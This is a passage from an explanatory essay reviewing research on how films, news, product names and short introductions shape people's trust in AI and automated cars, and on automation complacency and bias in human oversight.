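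Science fiction did predict change in combination with other habits. Among people who regularly followed technology news, science fiction fans ended up more supportive than people who never watched it (2.89 against 2.30). Among science fiction fans, those who often talked about technology with family and friends ended up much less supportive than those who never did (1.77 against 2.65). Brewer and colleagues had predicted the result for news followers, reasoning that hopeful coverage makes film villains seem implausible. They had not predicted the lower support among fans who often talked about technology, and suggest that menacing robots are more fun to talk about. Together, the combinations raised the explained share of variation in opinions from 48.5% to 49.3%, so they can't have mattered much for most people.

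The first round of the survey also asked people what first came to mind about AI. About 13% mentioned a danger and 9% a benefit, although news coverage leaned towards benefits. About 11% mentioned a work of fiction, most often *The Terminator*. Those who watched more science fiction were more likely to mention fictional machines but no more likely to mention dangers or benefits, so many of them evidently knew of HAL or the Terminator without taking them as predictions.

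If hopeful news improved people's views of AI in 2020, the more negative coverage since then should have worsened them. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (2025) reports that Americans viewed AI science more negatively than science in general, and that their views did not improve between 2024 and 2025. The timing is consistent with the news having affected their views, but the researchers leave open whether media exposure was the cause.

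### People who remember killer robots

Several surveys have found that people who know more robot films like robots more, even though many of those films are about robots that kill people. If menacing films made people wary and friendly ones made them trusting, people who know many of both should not reliably be more trusting.

Riek, Adams and Robinson (2011), in *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, surveyed 287 people, nearly half of them at an immersive screening of *Blade Runner* in London and the rest online. Participants marked which of 12 robot films they had seen and completed a standard questionnaire on negative attitudes towards robots. Those who had seen more of the films had less negative attitudes, with a correlation of 0.28, more than twice the usual figure in cultivation research. The researchers had classed half the films, including *The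 Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as negative portrayals.

Individually, only *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* and *WALL-E* correlated with better attitudes, and all three have friendly robots. The correlations were tiny, at 0.12 or 0.13. Riek and colleagues state that they corrected for testing 12 films, but their published figures match the uncorrected calculation, and none of the three correlations would be statistically significant after the correction.

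Sundar, Waddell and Jung (2016), in *The Hollywood robot syndrome*, asked 379 older adults, with an average age of 66, about robots they remembered from films. Those who recalled more portrayals were less anxious about robots. Franklin Waddell, one of the researchers, told Penn State that this was true "regardless of the robot's characteristics". The films people named most often included both *The Terminator* and *WALL-E*. According to Green, in *Movies May Ease Fear of Robots, Study Finds*, participants could list up to three films, and 160 named one, 129 two and 90 three. Everyone named at least one, so the survey compares people who remembered one film with those who remembered two or three. At that age, the number of films people named may depend as much on memory as on what they have watched.

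In *Optimus Primed*, Banks (2020) ran a similar survey, asking 410 US adults of all ages to name up to nine robot characters from films, print and games. They rated how good each character was and how much sympathy they felt for it, then watched a video of a real humanoid robot called Ray. People who had given their characters higher ratings trusted Ray a little more and were more likely to accept an imaginary invitation to work with it. The two sets of ratings shared about 7% of their variation. The number of characters people recalled made no detectable difference, which seems to contradict Sundar and colleagues. But judging by the published statistics, Banks ran this test on only about 49 people, too few to be confident of detecting even the correlation that Riek and colleagues found.

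Familiarity is one explanation for the pattern. Riek and colleagues cite psychologist Gordon Allport's contact theory, in which people become less prejudiced against a group as they meet more of its members. Even a film about a murderous robot might therefore make robots seem less strange, which would explain why the number of films matters more than their tone. This explanation fits less well with the six-month survey, in which regular viewers of science fiction did not become more supportive of AI, or with the finding that students came to understand care robots far better without becoming clearly more willing to use one.

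Another explanation is that people who are excited by technology watch more films about it and would have liked robots anyway. Riek and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, which is hard to dismiss because they studied a cinema audience. Such self-selection would produce a correlation in a single-day survey but no change over six months, and Brewer and colleagues found no such change. In their first round, science fiction viewing also had no clear relationship with support for AI once they allowed for characteristics such as education and reliance on technology.

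Banks's results suggest that feelings about the characters also matter, and Green reports that sympathetic, humanlike robots reduced the older adults' anxiety the most. But Banks's participants rated the fictional robots a few minutes before they rated the real one. Someone who likes robots in general, or who tends to give high ratings, would rate both highly even if films had no influence.

Researchers may also be wrong about which films people find menacing. For *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) asked 1,222 people in the United States how positively various films and series portrayed AI. Only 35% called the *Terminator* films negative, while 16% called them positive and 40% a mix. For *2001*, 21% said positive and 19% negative. The Terminator also received one of the highest sympathy ratings in Banks's survey.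 This is understandable, because in the second film the same model of robot protects a boy and finally has itself destroyed to save humanity.

An experimenter could separate these explanations by assigning people at random to a friendly robot film, a menacing one or a film without robots.

| Explanation | Expected effect of the friendly film | Expected effect of the menacing film |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | Warmer attitudes | Warmer attitudes |
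| Sympathy for characters | Warmer attitudes | Cooler attitudes, unless viewers like the villain |
| Self-selection by fans | None | None |

Appel and colleagues tested only a friendly film, with too few people to distinguish a modest effect from none. On current evidence, self-selection probably explains most of the correlation, and sympathy could explain some of the rest. The surveys give filmmakers little reason to expect another friendly robot to make audiences noticeably more trusting, or another killer robot to make them noticeably more careful.

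### Taking fiction as realistic

Nader and colleagues found that people who named entertainment as a source of information about AI were no more likely than others to believe that AI could take over the world. People's opinions were more closely related to whether they thought entertainment portrayed AI realistically. Among people with a definite view of the future of AI, 83% of those who thought the portrayals were realistic were optimistic, compared with 64% of those who didn't. Nader and colleagues describe the first group as 2.8 times more likely to be optimistic, but that figure is a ratio of odds, and the ratio of the percentages is 1.3.

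People who found screen AI realistic were also less likely to say AI could replace human jobs (54% against 69%) or run surveillance on people (45% against 59%). They were slightly more likely to say it could take over the world (24% against 19%), but that gap could be due to chance. Perhaps fiction had drawn their attention to robots and away from more ordinary harms. It is just as possible that optimists find films about advanced AI more convincing. The survey was conducted only once, so it can't show which explanation is right.

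In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) studied how people use these stories. They interviewed 60 Budapest students, none of them studying science or technology, half before ChatGPT was released and half in 2024 and 2025. Asked to imagine a terrible future with AI, the students readily described robot wars and machine dictatorships, and about a third used a film title as shorthand. Their descriptions of a wonderful future were short and vague, such as better healthcare and education. Most did not expect the films to come true, but they thought milder versions of the same problems might occur.

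The interviews suggest that friendly machines in fiction have left people with few detailed pictures of a good future. One student mentioned *WALL-E*, which has a lovable robot as its hero, but as an example of a bad future in which people sit at home with nothing to do. Interviews with sixty students in one city can't establish how common such readings are. A reassuring impression can also affect oversight without being detailed, because a vague assumption that computers get things right is enough to make someone skip a check.

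### From attitudes to checking

None of the surveys or experiments in this section recorded how closely people checked a machine. They recorded support for AI, anxiety about robots, willingness to use a robot and ratings of trust, all of which are poor predictors of how closely people check.

Banks's survey comes closest to measuring the kind of trust that seems to reduce checking, because it asked people to rate whether Ray was reliable and capable. People who felt more sympathy for fictional robots rated Ray slightly higher on that scale and on sincerity. But their feelings about the characters did not predict how they explained what a robot is and how it works. Fiction may influence how much people like a machine without giving them a definite idea of what it can do.

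The quantitative studies of fiction also predate ChatGPT. When Banks's participants watched the video of Ray, few people had much experience with humanoid robots, so they could draw on films instead. People who use a chatbot every day have a better source of information about AI than *WALL-E*, if they check enough of the chatbot's answers to notice its mistakes.

A direct test would be easy to design but would need many participants. Researchers could show people a friendly or a menacing film, ask them the next day to work with an AI assistant that makes planted errors, and count how many of its answers they verify. Suppose the two films differed in their effect on beliefs by 0.17 standard deviations, as the hopeful and frightening sentences did, and beliefs correlated with checking at 0.3. The films would then differ in their effect on checking by only 0.05 standard deviations, and researchers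 would need about 12,000 participants for a four-in-five chance of detecting it. Researchers have more often studied the effect of what people read about a particular system just before they use it, which is much cheaper to test.

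## Does a reassuring name or introduction make people watch a system less?

Two experiments with automated cars suggest that a few minutes of reassuring information can change where drivers look, where they keep their hands and how fast they react. Researchers have tested this link between depiction and oversight better than any other, because they can describe the same machine differently to two groups and record what each group does. The evidence is strongest for driving, because researchers studying chatbots have mostly asked people only for their impressions.

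### Six collisions in a simulator

For *Introduction Matters* (2018), Moritz Körber, Eva Baseler and Klaus Bengler put 40 people in a driving simulator for a 17-minute highway trip. The simulated car had conditional automation, or Level 3 on the industry's scale from 0 to 5, which means that it drives itself and lets the driver do something else, but the driver must take over when the car signals. Participants had another task to do during the trip, and three situations gave them a reason to intervene. Intervening was optional in the first and third, but in the second, a driver who did nothing would hit an obstacle.

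Before the trip, some participants received information meant to raise their trust in the car, and the others received information meant to lower it. *Driver Research*, an article by the simulator company FAAC, describes the two versions. Both groups watched a video on how automated cars work, but the trust-lowering version ended with a driver taking control as a matter of convenience. Both groups also read an overview of the system. The trust-lowering version said the driver might have to take over at any time, while the other said this was possible but unlikely.

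People who had the reassuring introduction reported more trust than the wary group. They spent less time looking at the road and the instruments and more time on their other task. When the obstacle appeared, they took control an average of 1,154 milliseconds later, in which time a car at 120 kilometres an hour covers about 38 metres. Six of them hit the obstacle, while nobody in the wary group did.

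With so few collisions, the difference might be luck. The simulator maker Realtime Technologies' *Human Factors Research* gives the reassured group's collision rate as 30%, which implies that each group had 20 people. Suppose the introductions made no difference, and six of the 40 people would have crashed whichever one they received. The probability that all six would end up in the reassured group is

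20/40 × 19/39 × 18/38 × 17/37 × 16/36 × 15/35 ≈ 0.010.

Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided *p*-value of about 0.02, which allows for the possibility that all six crashes could have happened in the wary group instead. Chance alone would produce a split this lopsided in about one such experiment in 50. But if just one of the six crashes had happened in the wary group, the *p*-value would have been about 0.18, which most researchers would treat as inconclusive. The differences in gaze and reaction time make the result more believable than the crashes alone do.

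A bigger problem is that the groups differed in more than what they read and watched. According to FAAC, everyone also took a two-minute practice drive in which the car signalled them to take over. The reassured group did this on an empty road, while the wary group had to do it at short notice to avoid a broken-down vehicle, almost exactly the emergency that came later. That practice could explain much of the wary group's faster reaction. It less obviously explains how much they watched the road, although many people would look up more often after a near miss. The experiment is therefore good evidence that words, pictures and a scare together can change vigilance, but weaker evidence about words alone.

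Accounts of the two optional situations conflict. Körber and colleagues state that the odds of overruling the car were 3.65 to 5 times higher in the reassured group. This is odd, because people who trust a system more would normally overrule it less. FAAC and Realtime Technologies both report that the wary drivers took control more often, 2.5 times as often according to Realtime Technologies. These could be the same results with the groups swapped, since a ratio of 2.5 is compatible with those odds. If ten of the 20 people in one group overruled the car and four of the 20 in the other did, the first group would have intervened 2.5 times as often, with odds four times as high. If the reassured group really did overrule the car more, perhaps those drivers felt relaxed enough to treat it as a matter of taste. Either way, there was no failure to catch in these situations, so they are weak evidence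 about oversight.

The reassuring text was also wrong for this trip. It described a take-over as unlikely, but one became necessary within 17 minutes. If the car had required a take-over only once in several years, the same drivers could have looked away just as much and hardly ever had an accident because of it.

### One car with two names

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020) describes an experiment on a real road. The 90 participants were licensed drivers from the Washington, D.C., area who had never driven a car with partial automation (Level 2), which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. They learned to use the Super Cruise system in a 2018 Cadillac whose logos and branding the researchers had removed or covered.

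Half the drivers were told the system was called "AutonoDrive", in materials that emphasized its capabilities and convenience. The others were told it was called "DriveAssist", in materials that emphasized its limits and the driver's responsibility. Each driver got this information from a booklet, a video or an in-person demonstration. Neither version contained anything false or left out important safety information. Each person then drove about 31 miles on a highway, with a researcher in the passenger seat.

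Nearly everyone in both groups knew they still had to pay attention to the road, but the AutonoDrive group spent more of the drive with their hands away from the wheel and their feet away from the pedals. They were also more likely to take at least five seconds to respond when the system unexpectedly switched off. At the road's speed limit of 60 miles an hour, a car travels about 134 metres in that time.

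The slow responses are better evidence of a problem than drivers taking their hands off the wheel, because Cadillac designed Super Cruise for hands-free driving. A driver who took five seconds to notice that nobody was steering was not supervising the system well.

Knowing a rule is evidently not enough to make people follow it closely. One likely reason is that "pay attention" doesn't specify how much attention, so drivers decide based on what they think the car can handle. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety reports that the AutonoDrive group was more likely to believe the car would respond to a construction worker standing in the road or to a vehicle drifting into its lane from the side. All the training materials explicitly stated that it would not. Someone with that false belief could sincerely agree to pay attention and still look at the road less often than the car requires.

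Driving the car did not correct these beliefs. Participants tended to become more confident afterwards, and many of the differences between the groups persisted or grew. This is understandable, since a 31-mile drive on a good highway rarely includes a worker standing in the lane. Trouble-free experience can make people less attentive whatever they have read, but here the introduction affected how confident they were before they drove.

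The experiment changed the name and the emphasis of the materials together, so it can't show how much the name contributed. The published summaries also don't report separate effects for the booklet, the video and the demonstration.

### Reassurance or warning?

In the driving experiments, reassured people watched less than warned people. Neither experiment had a group with a neutral introduction, so it's unclear whether reassurance lowered vigilance or warnings raised it.

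Suppose drivers watch the road 50% of the time after a reassuring introduction and 70% of the time after a warning. If they would watch it 60% of the time after a neutral introduction, reassurance lowered their attention by ten points and the warning raised it by ten. If they would watch it 50% of the time after a neutral introduction, reassurance had no effect and the warning caused the whole difference. In that case, drivers would already expect so much of an automated car that a brochure could hardly make them expect more.

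FAAC leans towards the second interpretation. It calls Körber and colleagues' reassured drivers the "control group" and describes them as people whose existing ideas about automation went unchallenged. But these drivers had read that they would probably not need to take over, which is itself reassuring. A better control group would learn how to operate the car but not how often drivers must take over, and would know the system only by a meaningless code.

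A carmaker choosing between two brochures doesn't need to know which interpretation is right, because the cautious brochure leads to more watchful drivers either way. But the distinction matters for the hypothesis that reassuring depictions weaken oversight, because if the whole effect came from the warnings, removing every reassuring advertisement would leave drivers as inattentive as before.

Li, Ye and colleagues, in *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust* (2025), came closer to testing words alone. Thirty people in a driving simulator each approached a foggy junction 16 times in an automated car. Depending on the group, the car detected obstacles correctly 100%, 75% or 50% of the time. Before each trial, a screen described the car's reliability in positive or negative terms. The main effects they report came from the car's actual reliability. When the car was more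 reliable, people trusted it more but were less aware of what was happening around them. The experiment would probably have missed a modest effect of the wording, because it had only ten people at each level of reliability and everyone saw both kinds of wording.

### What drivers read into a name

Drivers' views of what is safe differ with a system's name, even when they know only the name. In 2018, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,005 drivers by telephone. Interviewers asked each driver about two of five Level 2 systems, chosen at random, and gave the name of each system but not the make of car (Teoh, 2020, *What's in a name?*). Drivers were more likely to consider each behaviour in the survey safe when the system was called Autopilot than when it had any of the other four names.

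In IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48% of the drivers who answered about Autopilot thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other system names. Six percent thought it would be fine to nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3% for the others. About 800 people answered about each name, so chance can't plausibly explain a 15-point gap.

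Random assignment makes this good evidence about names, but it has two limits. Tesla's Autopilot had been in the news for years by 2018, so some of the 48% may have been influenced by what they already knew about it, such as a demonstration video they had seen. Also, the drivers were describing what they thought was safe in a car that most of them had never driven, so the survey links a name to a belief but does not show what those people would do on the road.

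Names can also make people too cautious. At most a third of drivers thought it was safe to take their hands off the wheel with Super Cruise, although it was the only one of the five systems that allowed it. A name that gave everyone an accurate idea of Super Cruise would have raised that figure.

IIHS later surveyed about 600 owners who regularly used their cars' partial automation. *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (IIHS, 2022) reports how many were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, though none of the cars were.

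| System | Drivers in the 2018 survey who thought hands-off driving would be safe | Regular users comfortable treating the car as self-driving (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot (Tesla) | 48% | 42% |
| Super Cruise (Cadillac) | 33% or fewer | 53% |
| ProPILOT Assist (Nissan) | 33% or fewer | 12% |

Super Cruise has the highest figure in the last column instead of Autopilot, which suggests that the name isn't the main influence on owners. Super Cruise users may differ because they have spent many hours driving with their hands in their laps. IIHS also notes that the system's television commercials showed drivers clapping along to a song. It suspects that "Assist" in Nissan's name reminds drivers that they are still in charge, but Nissan's system also required hands on the wheel, and the owners of the three makes differed in age and sex. Because people choose their own cars, a survey of owners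 can't separate the effects of a name from those of the advertising, the design or the buyer's temperament.

### The California case against Tesla

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) concluded that two names Tesla used were misleading. It had filed accusations against the company in November 2023, objecting to the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and to a statement on Tesla's website about trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat" (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). The cars could not drive without supervision when Tesla published these claims, and the DMV said they still couldn't.

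Tesla argued that the DMV had waited too long, since the department had known about the names from the time Tesla began using them in 2014 and 2016, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023). The company also claimed that the case violated its right to free speech. Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024) reported that an administrative judge declined to dismiss the case in June 2024. The judge held a five-day hearing in July 2025.

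The judge sided with the DMV. According to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*, the judge wrote that the use of "Autopilot" was part of "a long but unlawful tradition" of misleading consumers through ambiguity, and that the name "Full Self-Driving" was "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars in the state for 30 days. On December 16, 2025, the DMV adopted the judge's findings but softened the penalty. It put the manufacturing suspension permanently on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with "Autopilot" or have its dealer licence suspended.

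By then, Tesla had changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In February 2026, the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed that the company had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licences. A few days earlier, Tesla had sued to overturn the finding, arguing that the DMV had never proved that consumers were confused about whether they could safely leave the driving to the car.

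The IIHS telephone survey counts against that argument, because nearly half the drivers who answered about Autopilot thought they could let go of the wheel. Tesla's own evidence may also count against it. Electrek, which is very critical of Tesla, reports that a poll the company commissioned for the case found that the names had at least partly confused about a third of buyers.

IIHS president David Harkey acknowledged in 2019 that Tesla's manual told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. But in the AAA Foundation's experiment, people came away with false beliefs that their training materials had explicitly contradicted. Correct instructions in a manual may therefore do little to change the impression people have already formed from a system's name.

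Still, Tesla's argument points to a gap in the evidence. The DMV had to show that the advertising was misleading, not that it made any driver watch the road less. In some fatal crashes, Autopilot was engaged and the car had not detected the driver's hands on the wheel. A misleading name could have contributed to such crashes, but so could boredom, a phone or months of uneventful trips.

It is hard to prove even that people saw a reassuring claim. On October 16, 2026, a US appeals court ruled that California customers could not sue Tesla as a group over its self-driving claims. According to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026), a lower court had found that thousands of buyers had probably seen a statement on Tesla's website that its cars had all the hardware needed for full self-driving. The appeals judges said the customers could not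 show that everyone in the group had seen it. The judges did not decide whether the statement was false, and the case continues.

Tesla has begun calling the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, reports that Germany had called the old name misleading. The US site still uses "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026).

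The change of name could provide the missing evidence. Since 2021, Tesla's cars have used a driver-facing camera to check whether drivers are watching the road, so the company could compare the same European drivers' attention before and after the change. Comparing Europeans with Americans would be less useful, because the version that Dutch regulators approved in April 2026 is more restrictive than the American one. People will also remember the old name for a while, so a small change in attention in the first months would not prove that names don't matter.

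### Caring and manipulative chatbots

A priming statement is a short description of a system that people receive just before they use it. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 310 people to read one of three such statements about a mental health chatbot. One group read that the chatbot was caring, another that it had no motives, and the third that it was manipulative and would try to deceive them. According to MIT News, participants then talked to the chatbot for about 30 minutes and rated it. Half of each group used a program based on GPT-3, an early large language model, and the other half used a version of ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules.

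Unlike the driving experiments, this one had a neutral group, and people believed the reassuring statement far more often than the warning. A version of the MIT story in Solar Daily reports that 88% of the caring group, 79% of the neutral group and only 44% of the manipulative group believed what they had read. Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* (2023) reports that only 24% of the manipulative group perceived the chatbot as malicious. The two figures for that group may measure different things, but in both reports most of the group did not accept the warning.

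Pat Pataranutaporn told Axios that people may have ignored the warning because they tend to see things positively or want to judge an AI for themselves. A simpler reason is that most of them probably saw no sign of manipulation. The chatbot was not set up to deceive anyone, so people who ignored the warning were right to. The wary drivers in Körber and colleagues' experiment had a near miss during practice, which made their warning much easier to believe.

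People who believed that the chatbot was caring also rated it as more trustworthy and effective. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the study randomly assigned only the statement people read, not what they ended up believing. Someone who had an unusually good conversation might well have concluded both that the chatbot cared and that it was effective.

The introduction could also change the chatbot's replies. Pataranutaporn told Scientific American that people who thought the AI was caring spoke to it more positively, and its replies became more positive too. People who expected manipulation were more negative, and so were the replies they got. This happened with GPT-3 but not with ELIZA. Unlike drivers who hear different introductions to the same car, people who expect different things from a language model may get different answers from it, so a difference in their ratings can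 partly reflect a real difference in what they saw.

These results don't show that the caring introduction made people less vigilant. Participants had no planted errors to find, and it is unclear what checking a supportive conversation would involve. The statements also described the chatbot's purpose rather than its performance, and in Sato and colleagues' analysis, only trust in a system's performance was associated with looking less. A more relevant experiment would tell one group that a chatbot is accurate, tell another that it is error-prone and tell a third nothing, then give everyone the same answers, mistakes included, and count how many answers they looked up.

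### Expecting more from anything called AI

A placebo is an inert treatment that can make patients feel better because they expect it to, and researchers have run similar experiments with sham AI. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) asked 28 students to click on targets with an ordinary office mouse. In one round, the students had no supposed AI help. In another, a pop-up window claimed that AI was correcting jerky movements. In a third, the students rested one hand on a sensor that supposedly let an AI adjust the mouse to their heart rate and sweat. The researchers also staged a small error while "connecting" to the AI to make the story more convincing.

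Students expected to do better in both rounds with the sham AI. Their speed and accuracy did not clearly change, and they did not rate the work as easier or the mouse as more usable. The researchers chose the sample size to detect medium-sized effects, so they could have missed smaller ones.

Earlier results were mixed. Von Felten and colleagues describe an experiment by Kosch and colleagues in which people solved word puzzles with a system that supposedly adapted to them. They thought they had performed better with it, but they hadn't. In other experiments, people reacted faster with a sham AI. Kloft and colleagues (2024) told some participants that an AI would make them worse at telling letters apart. These participants still expected to do better with it, both in the original experiment and when the researchers repeated it. As with the supposedly manipulative chatbot, a verbal warning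 did little to lower people's expectations.

Leffrang and Mueller, whose work von Felten and colleagues also summarize, tested something closer to reliance. Labelling an ordinary statistical model "AI" changed how people perceived it but not how much they took its advice. Langer and colleagues found that people thought a system was more complex and competent when it was called "AI" rather than a "computer", although in some uses they also thought it less fair and trusted it less. So the label "AI" does not always reassure people, and it can change their opinions of a system without changing how they use it. Similarly, *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* reports that a clear change in beliefs led to only nuanced effects on reliance.

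Feedback may partly explain why introductions seemed to matter so much more in cars. People who click on a target see at once whether they have hit it, so a false expectation has little time to affect what they do. The drivers got no such signal while the automation was working, because looking away had no consequences until something went wrong. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026) similarly notes that researchers have observed placebo effects where quality is subjective or hard to verify. A chatbot's legal citation is easy to read but tedious to verify, so checking one is more like supervising an automated car than clicking on a target. If feedback is the explanation, introductions should affect how often people check citations more than how well they click on targets.

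Another reason may be that the drivers' introductions described what the system could handle and when a person would have to step in, while the word "AI" conveys neither. A chatbot company could test this by varying one sentence on its opening screen, such as one about how often users should expect a wrong answer, and recording how many people open the sources.

### From a short introduction to a lifetime of films

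An introduction should affect people much more than a film does, although people who worry about friendly robots in films sometimes cite experiments like these. An introduction describes the exact system that the person is about to use, and it comes from researchers who seem to know the system well, a few minutes before the person needs the information. In the AAA Foundation's experiment, the drivers also had no experience of their own to weigh against it. Someone who watched *Big Hero 6* at nine and opens a chatbot ten years later has seen hundreds of other depictions in between, and has probably used the chatbot before.

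Körber and colleagues describe the difference in trust between their two groups as medium, which by the usual convention means about half a standard deviation. In the 2020 survey by Bingaman and colleagues, support for AI differed by 0.17 standard deviations between people who read the hopeful sentence and those who read the frightening one. Although trust and support are different measures, the specific introduction with a practice drive seems to have had about three times the effect of a general sentence.

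Ordinary journalism may have even less effect. In *Trust in Automation as a Matter of Media Influence* (2016), Feldhütter, Gold and colleagues showed 28 young adults two newspaper articles and a video about automated cars. One article covered risks and technical limits. In the other, a reporter grew confident during a ride in a prototype. Average trust rose by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, which could easily be chance. The researchers had chosen balanced coverage, so the effects of any reassuring and worrying parts may have cancelled out. They also had no comparison group and did not analyse where people looked.

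The articles and video did make participants expect automated driving to be more enjoyable, perhaps because they associated it with the sporty image of the BMW in the video. After 45 minutes of being driven in a simulator, their ratings fell back to about where they had started. In the AAA Foundation's experiment, by contrast, false beliefs about hazards outlasted the drive. People can tell in one trip whether being driven is fun, but it may take years, or an accident, to learn how the car responds to a worker in the road. Reassurance about rare failures is therefore likely to last longest, and those are often the failures that oversight is meant to catch.

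Repetition is the main advantage films have over an introduction. No experiment has shown people friendly robots for 20 years, and small effects could add up over that time. But even cultivation research, which studies long-term exposure to media, has found correlations of only about 0.1. Films might instead affect how people respond to an introduction. The chatbot users who disregarded a warning already had some idea of what AI is like, which could have come from films, advertisements or other software that wasn't designed to trick them. Pataranutaporn and colleagues' experiment can't distinguish between these sources.

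Product names and advertisements are much closer to the introductions in these experiments. They describe a specific product, come from the company that made it, and usually concern what it can do. An owner also sees the name repeatedly for as long as they have the car.

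## Why do people stop checking machines that usually work?

People may lose interest in watching a reliable machine regardless of what they've been told about it. They have other things to do and find nothing wrong when they check, so they check less often. If this explains most inattention, then after a year of uneventful trips, drivers who read a cautious brochure will be about as inattentive as drivers who read a reassuring one, and friendly depictions of AI will hardly affect oversight.

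Psychologists have studied this inattention under two names. Automation complacency occurs when people monitor an automated system less closely and miss its failures as a result, as when a pilot fails to notice that the autopilot has drifted off course. Automation bias occurs when people rely on a system's advice, or on the absence of a warning, instead of looking for information themselves. For example, a pilot might shut down a healthy engine because of a computer's fire warning, without checking the engine's gauges.

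### The work that automation leaves to people

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation leaves people with work they do badly. Engineers in process plants automate the tasks they can and leave the rest, usually including watching the automation, to the operator. Bainbridge wrote, citing experiments by the psychologist Norman Mackworth, that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens.

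In Mackworth's best-known test, people watched a pointer move around a blank clock face and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed roughly 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and 26% in the second. Most people could evidently still do the job after half an hour, but the extra misses matter in a plant that depends on someone noticing one rare fault.

Bainbridge added that operators will not monitor a system effectively if it has worked acceptably for a long time. An alarm helps, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Managers can make operators keep a log of the readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

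Even an attentive operator can't check each decision as the computer makes it, because the company installed the computer to decide faster or better than a person could. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Many users of AI are in a similar position, because they often ask a chatbot questions they don't know the answer to.

Operators also lose skills they don't use, so the person who has to take over when a system fails may be out of practice. Some recent evidence of this with AI comes from Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who studied Polish clinics that introduced an AI system for spotting precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. This was not a randomized trial, so changes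 in the patients or workload may have contributed to the drop. In a randomized trial by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026), 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one, and the gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. So even people who check an AI system as often as before may catch a smaller share of its errors.

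### Constant and changing reliability

Bainbridge's paper made an argument but included few measurements. Ten years later, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experiments to measure how complacency affects performance. The researchers had 40 people operate a simple flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. In the main experiment, participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the gauges and corrected faults. When the automation missed a fault, the participant was supposed to notice it and press a key.

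For some participants, the automation caught the same share of faults throughout. For others, it alternated between high and low reliability every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the first group was much worse at detecting the automation's failures. Overall, the first group detected about 33% of them and the second about 82%.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. The automation caught 14 at high reliability and nine at low reliability. Surprisingly, when reliability stayed constant, people monitored about equally badly whether the automation missed two faults every ten minutes or seven. Steady performance seems to have made people inattentive even when the performance was poor.

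The researchers take their explanation from the psychologist Ellen Langer. People form an idea of a device when they first encounter it, and they stop revising that idea if the device keeps behaving the same way. If its reliability varies, they keep revising it. On this account, depictions of AI could supply the first idea.

A lack of feedback may also have contributed. When the automation missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on. If the participant missed the fault too, the program reset the gauge after ten seconds. A participant who was looking elsewhere therefore got no sign of the fault, and could have concluded that a poor system was excellent.

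All participants received the same instructions, so the instructions alone cannot explain the gap between the groups. The researchers told participants that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it. But the researchers also told them to focus on steering and fuel, which may have encouraged both groups to neglect the gauges.

In the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off without warning. People who were used to constant automation then detected more faults, but still fewer than the other group, so even a total failure did not fully restore their attention.

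### How attention drifts away

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments on complacency and automation bias and explains both through attention. In this account, a person starts with some tendency to leave the automation unchecked, a tendency that varies with the person's personality and attitudes and with how reliable and consistent the system is.

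The tendency has little effect until the person is busy. When manual tasks compete with the automated one, the person gives the manual tasks more attention because neglecting them has immediate consequences. They look at the automated task less often, or look at it without taking in what they see. Their knowledge of what the system is doing goes out of date, but this causes no problems while the system works.

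When people pay less attention and nothing bad happens, they are encouraged to pay even less. Parasuraman and Manzey compare this to what other psychologists call "learned carelessness". People who notice a failure become more watchful, at least until the system has worked well for a while, but those who miss it continue to check less and less.

The same inattention can produce two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. In an error of commission, they follow wrong advice even though better information is available. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) measured both in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, with students in a flight simulation. Students with a computerized aid missed 41% of the events that the aid failed to flag, while students without the aid missed 3% of the same events. When the aid recommended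 something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

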